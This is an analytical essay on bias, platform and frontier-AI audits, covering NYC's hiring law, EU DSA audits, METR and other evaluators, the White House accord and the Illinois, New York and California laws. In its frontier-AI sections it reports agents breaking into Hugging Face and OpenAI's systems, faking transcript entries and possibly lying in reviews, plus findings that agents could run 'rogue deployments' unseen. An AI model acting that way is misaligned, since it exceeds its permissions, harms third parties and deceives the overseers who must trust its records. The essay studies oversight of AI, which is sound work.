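In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

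In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department had picked those 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits. Its review therefore skipped employers that had not published one, including any that were hiding a bad result. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

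Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it can. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But applicants can rarely tell whether an employer needed an audit, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

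The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. On 1 October 2026 the department and two other city agencies warned that companies that rely on an algorithm remain responsible for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department's biggest recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

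Connecticut's legislators drew on Local Law 144 for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but they left out the audit requirement. Employers there will have to tell applicants about the software and the data it uses, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and users' complaints. Its heaviest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A platform therefore can't avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it, and outsiders know which platforms must publish a report, which they can't know for New York employers. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*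 could thus name the two designated services, Temu and XNXX, whose reports were missing when the others published theirs in late 2025.

Article 37 of the act requires a yearly independent audit. The platform pays for it, and the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each obligation, according to Google's response to its own audit (2025). The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. An auditor that can't examine something or reach an opinion must explain why, under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

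Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). FTI Consulting audited X.

The auditors were much more willing to criticise their clients than the evidence on client-paid audits would suggest. In the first round, in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative report, all but Wikipedia, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that published their reports had received negative ones. Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. By comparison, about 7 percent of US grant recipients received a negative opinion in 2015.

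Nearly every service got the same overall result, so it is of little use for judging which platforms are better. A service that fails one obligation can end up in the same category as one that fails ten. The opinions on individual obligations are more useful. In the second round, Article 16(5) received the most negative opinions. It requires platforms to promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG, auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43 percent of reports and a positive opinion with comments in another 19 percent. So even on this rule, many platforms did better than others.

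An auditor may also risk less by giving a client a negative opinion when all the client's competitors receive one too. The client can hardly expect to find a more lenient auditor if nearly all auditors report failures, and it can fix a failure such as a late notification without changing its business.

### Where auditors declined to conclude

Auditors were less willing to give opinions on obligations when the Commission was already investigating a platform's compliance with them. Seven services were under formal investigation in the first round. According to KPMG, auditors declined to give an opinion on some obligations at all seven, and gave no overall opinion on two. An auditor has some reason to avoid contradicting a regulator that may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen, but this left readers without an independent opinion on the matters that worried the regulator most.

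FTI, by contrast, gave X unfavourable opinions on some of the obligations under investigation. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the switch as X's alternative to carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, and a single case can't establish a pattern. Still, other auditors could reasonably conclude that a critical opinion on a disputed obligation might lose them a client.

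Auditors also struggled with the act's broadest duty, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or examine these risks properly, especially those from the systems that recommend content. It also notes that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms. Companies therefore have some control over audits under both laws, since an EU platform can influence what it takes to pass and a New York employer can decide whether it needs an audit.

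KPMG found that some of the platforms' own risk assessments were very short and others very long, and that some left out how likely or how serious each risk was. An auditor can check whether a platform sent a notice on time, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has done enough about a risk when nobody has defined "enough". Even figures can be difficult to check. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) reviewed the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

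### What compulsion brought out

The two mandates differ in most of the features that determine what outsiders can learn.

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | The employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor produces | Selection rates and impact ratios | An opinion on each obligation |
| Standard | No pass mark | Compliance with the act, sometimes against the platform's own benchmarks |
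| Auditor's access | The law doesn't specify it | Platforms must provide relevant data and access to premises |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with no central collection | A public version of the audit report and the platform's response |
| Enforcement | Mostly after complaints | The Commission investigates and can fine |

New York's law produced figures that outsiders could use. Gerchick and colleagues assembled a public dataset covering 22 vendors' tools, and they could detect missing data and suspicious test results only because auditors had to report their numbers, not just state that the software had passed. One auditor also reported whether software had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers never saw it publish a failure.

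The EU's audits let outsiders compare how platforms handled the same duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses them to compare how social media companies let influencers label paid posts. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* called the first reports and audits the most comprehensive independent analysis of these platforms so far. Nearly all of these reports included failures, which a platform publishing voluntarily would have had little reason to disclose.

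It is less clear whether the audits led to enforcement. KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations by the Commission. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG links the investigations to platforms' answers to the Commission's requests, not to the audits.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the city before using covered software, and that the city publish all audits in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or removing a bad result, but an employer could still decide that its software wasn't covered. The city could close that gap by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. An employer that filed neither would be in breach, and investigators could check whether the signed statements were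 true.

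## Outside audits that AI developers accept by choice

Frontier AI developers have had even more freedom than New York employers, who can avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover their software. In most outside examinations so far, the developer has picked the evaluator, agreed on what the evaluator may see and kept some control over what it publishes. In 2026, some developers began to give up part of that control.

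### From testing models to examining companies

The first outside evaluators tested models shortly before release. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, did this for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. Many people in AI safety assumed that METR kept testing new models, but according to the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work informal and said it had no formal arrangements with developers. Some developers may therefore have had a reputation for being audited by METR when they weren't.

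Testing before release later covered more risks. OpenAI had outside groups test, among other things, how long GPT-5 could work unaided, whether it would deceive its developers and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. But it is hard to know whether such results apply outside the test settings, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The tests can also come too late, because developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

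Evaluators have since begun to review developers' own arguments that their models are safe. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees, according to METR (2025). The next year, METR reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published its original review alongside one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This process resembles a financial audit, in which managers make claims and the auditor checks them. But a reviewer who starts from the company's argument may miss a risk that the company left out.

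For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write as they work. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust against the companies' defences.

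None of the four companies could veto the report, but until a company approved the release of its own information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant.

If a developer is missing from such a report, outsiders can't tell whether it refused to take part, left after a bad result or was never invited. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that even the name of a developer METR is working with can be secret. In Milgrom's theory, buyers assume the worst of a silent seller only if they know he is withholding something, so they have no reason to suspect a developer that leaves in secret.

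### Testing by governments

Some developers also let governments test their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced the first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The U.S. AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has a similar voluntary agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*.

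In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. CAISI tests for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the government didn't disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do if a model tested badly. Outsiders therefore don't know what the companies have promised to do about the results.

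A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the developer, so it avoids the main weakness of audits paid for by the client. But as long as testing is voluntary, the tester still needs the developer's cooperation. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026).

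### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

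| | What the investigators could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Related behaviour in training since May; a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training led to it, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved | The internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
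| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | OpenAI's systems directly; they had to request data |

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more data each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI provided a much larger one. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message-board activity.

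That was a real check on OpenAI's evidence, but on other points the auditors had to take the company's word. For example, OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated it after the incident.

The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators didn't catch the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule out that it had.

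OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

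METR took no payment for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Like an auditor that depends on a client's fees, it also had a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, because it can't investigate a developer without the developer's permission. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

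A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return for more data, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' report gave readers some way to check OpenAI's version, though the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report or tried to verify it.

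METR and Redwood had weaker publication rights in another project at OpenAI that summer, a review of the system that monitors the company's agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). People therefore can't judge how much the public will learn just from knowing that METR has examined a developer.

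### How far an auditor must trust the company

An audit provides less assurance if the auditor has to trust what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much assurance an audit provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's information and examine more of the company.

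| Level | What it involves | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
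| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If even the best current practice is only at level 1, an auditor may find a flaw the developer overlooked but has little chance of detecting that the developer forged its records.

METR's investigation at OpenAI had features of more than one level. Its team saw a lot of non-public data and tested whether it was complete, but OpenAI set the dates and could leave out records of other incidents. The team also found that some agents had inserted false entries in their own transcripts. AI auditors may therefore have to rule out deception by the systems as well as by the company.

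Brundage and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to help pay for research that would make levels 3 and 4 possible. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI developers and could gain work from these proposals. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their low rating of current practice, because that rating covers their own employers' work.

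### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
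2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, names no auditors and has no detailed standards for what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's text states that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense.

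On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to hire an auditor, form their internal teams and announce how they will introduce controls on their models. The deadline for minimum internal standards is 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to Reuters.

Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's board, and the accord doesn't mention publishing them. The board can use a private report to fix problems, which may be valuable in itself, but a hospital worried about AI-assisted attacks learns nothing from it. If each company sets its own standards, the auditor may also have to judge the company by rules that the company wrote, as sometimes happened with large platforms in the EU.

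Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the accord as a reason for people to have more confidence in AI companies. How much more confidence is justified depends on which auditors each company hires and what it lets them do.

### Who the developers let in

Anthropic and OpenAI had announced outside evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon followed. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors.

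In November OpenAI announced four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the evaluators' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
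| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Limited to a narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
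| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; selected models, documents and staff | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers work within OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey of bad behaviour METR had proposed.

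Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

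These restrictions affect what an evaluator can find. An engineer who knows about a neglected warning can point an outsider to it only if the two can talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, that fear would make its evaluators less effective.

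Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if OpenAI has the final say on so much of its scope. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but some of its evidence comes from the evaluators' own announcements. According to Apollo's announcement, for example, OpenAI may withhold information to protect intellectual property and choose which staff the evaluators can interview.

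Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for useful work that nobody had forced it to commission, but that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This also matters for the accord, whose third layer concerns whether a company's controls work. Apollo will examine some of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR may examine OpenAI's monitoring more broadly if METR and OpenAI can agree on the scope.

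Anthropic's arrangement with METR also has sceptics. Anthropic compares it to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns that six people will struggle just to keep up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both could be right, since six well-placed people may find serious problems but be unable to assure anyone that there are no others.

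Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR says it relies on donations, and it accepts free use of developers' models. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, also evaluates Anthropic. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

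### What the terms of an audit can reveal

All six companies signed the accord on the same day, at the White House, amid public alarm about AI incidents. No law required them to sign, but refusing would have embarrassed careful and careless developers alike. The result was pooling, in which both types sign and the signature doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

The terms a developer sets for evaluators can still distinguish it from other developers. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to a developer, and an audit costs it $4 million in staff time and security precautions. The evaluator finds a serious problem at a careless developer 80 percent of the time and never finds one at a careful developer. Outsiders trust any audited developer unless they hear of a problem.

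| | Evaluator can publish every finding | Developer can hide half the bad findings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that outsiders hear about a careless developer's problem | 80% | 40% |
| Careless developer's expected gain in reputation | $2 million | $6 million |
| Cost of the audit | $4 million | $4 million |
| Does the careless developer volunteer? | No | Yes |

The evaluator is equally skilled whether the audit is voluntary or mandatory, but outsiders can infer quality from the choice to be audited only when it is voluntary. Limits on an audit's scope also reduce what outsiders can infer. If OpenAI could steer an evaluator away from the training run with the worst problems, the evaluator would be less likely to find them. Choosing the largest run for METR's first assessment is therefore more reassuring than choosing a minor one would have been.

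An evaluator's right to disclose redactions also matters, because it lets outsiders know when a developer is withholding something. METR has that right at Anthropic, and Apollo has a version of it at OpenAI. The developer can still keep a trade secret, but the evaluator can warn readers if the missing information affects its conclusions.

Anthropic's terms for METR are stronger on access and freedom to publish than those OpenAI has announced for Apollo and Transluce. This is some evidence that Anthropic expects to do well under scrutiny, but the companies may also differ in how much they fear losing trade secrets. Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Its final terms may therefore reflect pressure from evaluators and the press during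 the negotiations as much as confidence in its own safety.

Developers may also invite evaluators to repair a damaged reputation, since they then have more to gain from an outsider's approval, just as a dishonest website could gain more from a privacy seal than a well-known shop could. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their programmes after disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Such audits can still be useful, but outsiders should pay more attention to how likely the evaluator is to find problems than to the developer's willingness to be audited.

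### Have developers kept their promises?

Outsiders would have better grounds to trust developers that accept scrutiny if those developers also kept their other commitments. The record is short and often disputed. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models' security, partly with independent experts. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the pledges didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

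A year later, MIT Technology Review found some progress, including on security testing and protecting models from insiders, but more work to do on public reporting and ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, which describes that review, adds that the companies might have made these changes without the pledge. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may avoid commenting on a change of government.

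OpenAI promised to devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said it had not kept that promise, while CEO Sam Altman reaffirmed it in 2024, according to The Decoder. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute without seeing how OpenAI used its computers, but an auditor with the right access could have. This is a good argument for auditing developers' promises as well as their models.

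The promises of September 2026 were easier to check because the evaluators published some of the terms. Within about a month, Anthropic had given METR most of what it had promised. OpenAI's first agreements, two months after Altman's pledge, gave its evaluators considerably less access than an employee has, although the company describes these agreements as a first phase.

A statistical test would need many more companies. Suppose only three of the accord's six signatories let evaluators publish freely, and those three had the best safety records. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so this would happen by luck one time in 20 if openness had nothing to do with safety. If only one company let evaluators publish freely, it would have the best record by luck one time in six. With so few companies, researchers also couldn't adjust for differences in size, products or how advanced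 their models are.

Safety is also hard to measure, because scrutiny brings incidents to light. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents in a year and evaluators help it find and disclose eight, while a more secretive developer has 20 and discloses four. A count of published incidents would make the first developer look twice as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. Some of the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed might have stayed hidden at a company that looked less carefully.

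Researchers could learn more by comparing projects within a single company. A developer might have its own staff assess all of its training runs and outside evaluators assess a random sample of them. Random selection would prevent the developer from steering the evaluators towards the safest runs. If the evaluators regularly found serious problems that the staff had missed, the audits would add something beyond the company's own checks.

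## Laws that require audits of frontier AI developers

AI developers can turn away an evaluator whose terms they dislike, but from 2028 the largest developers will no longer have that option in Illinois. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, will require them to be audited every year. The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require a comparable audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). New York adopted an audit requirement and then removed it, California has set up a voluntary scheme, and two members of Congress have drafted a mandate that would go further than Illinois's.

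### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its mandate to any "large frontier developer". A company is one if it meets both of these tests:

- It trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).
- Together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

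Such a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the first report. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire an auditor a year earlier, but no law requires them to keep one.

The audit covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A criminal attack on one hospital with a model's help would probably fall outside this definition,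 because people would be directing it and the damage would be too small. Brundage and colleagues proposed a wider audit that would also cover harms such as users' emotional dependence.

### Checking a developer against its own framework

Each large developer in Illinois must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework covers ten matters, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these and related duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework would keep people safe.

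Comparing developers by their audit results can be misleading when each is audited against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model until two outside teams have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If the first releases a model after only one team has tested it, the auditor must report a deviation. The second can skip outside testing altogether and still get a clean report.

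The penalties add to this problem. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so its lawyers have reason to keep the promises vague.

The auditor also checks whether developers obey the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which brings the audit closer to safety itself. If a company told the public that its model couldn't help build a weapon when its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor should report it. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that says little about its risks is less likely to violate it.

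### The developer still picks and pays

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and the report must name the people who did the work and disclose any conflicts of interest. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear, for instance, whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

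These rules don't remove an auditor's fear of losing a client, which seems to have made auditors of US grant recipients more lenient. The fear could be stronger in AI because there are few large developers. If the law covered eight companies and four firms audited two each, a firm that lost one client would lose half its income from these audits. SB 315 has none of the Gujarat reform's main protections, such as random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund.

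The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can make auditors read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The access rule does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so a developer might try to refuse both.

The law also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients. An engineer who knew about a neglected warning would therefore be safer reporting it to the attorney general than to the auditor.

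### What Illinois will publish and punish

The developer must publish the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The version given to state officials may also be redacted.

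In November 2026, METR reported in a voluntary review that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. A developer in Illinois could make the same argument about parts of its audit. But it couldn't withdraw in secret, as developers could from METR's report on four companies, because outsiders will know which companies owe a report.

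The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to invite an evaluator, an audit cost $4 million in staff time and security precautions. At that price, a company that cared only about direct costs might do better to skip the audit and pay the fine. But the attorney general could perhaps treat the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, and the publicity might cost the company more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so people harmed by a model get no new right to sue.

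### New York and California leave the audit optional

New York's RAISE Act originally required a yearly outside audit of a large developer's safety protocols, with a public summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act doesn't include this requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and Latham & Watkins also report that the final law doesn't require an audit, so press reports that it requires a single audit appear to be wrong.

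The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test, which Illinois later copied.

But the amendment did make voluntary audits more informative by requiring large developers to report, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Cooley notes that this requirement copies California's law, and Illinois has the same rule. A developer that used no outside evaluators must now make that clear, so readers can distinguish it from one that had an evaluation but didn't disclose it. The rule doesn't require the developer to publish what the evaluators wrote.

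California's working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits, but the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, left them out. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The first, SB 813, lets the state recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The second, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

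An earlier version of SB 813 could have helped good developers stand out by letting them show that they exceeded California's legal requirements. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting those requirements and another for systems that went substantially beyond them. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge.

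California's voluntary approach preserves audits as a signal of quality better than a mandate would, because outsiders can still see which developers chose to be audited. If the state keeps weak auditors off its register, a careless developer will also find it harder to hire a lenient one. However, the most careless developer can avoid audits altogether, and the people its models might harm can't force it to have one.

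### A federal draft that would judge safety

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft uses the same audit thresholds as Illinois but requires much more of the auditor. Every six months, a licensed IVO would have to decide whether the developer had followed its framework and also whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

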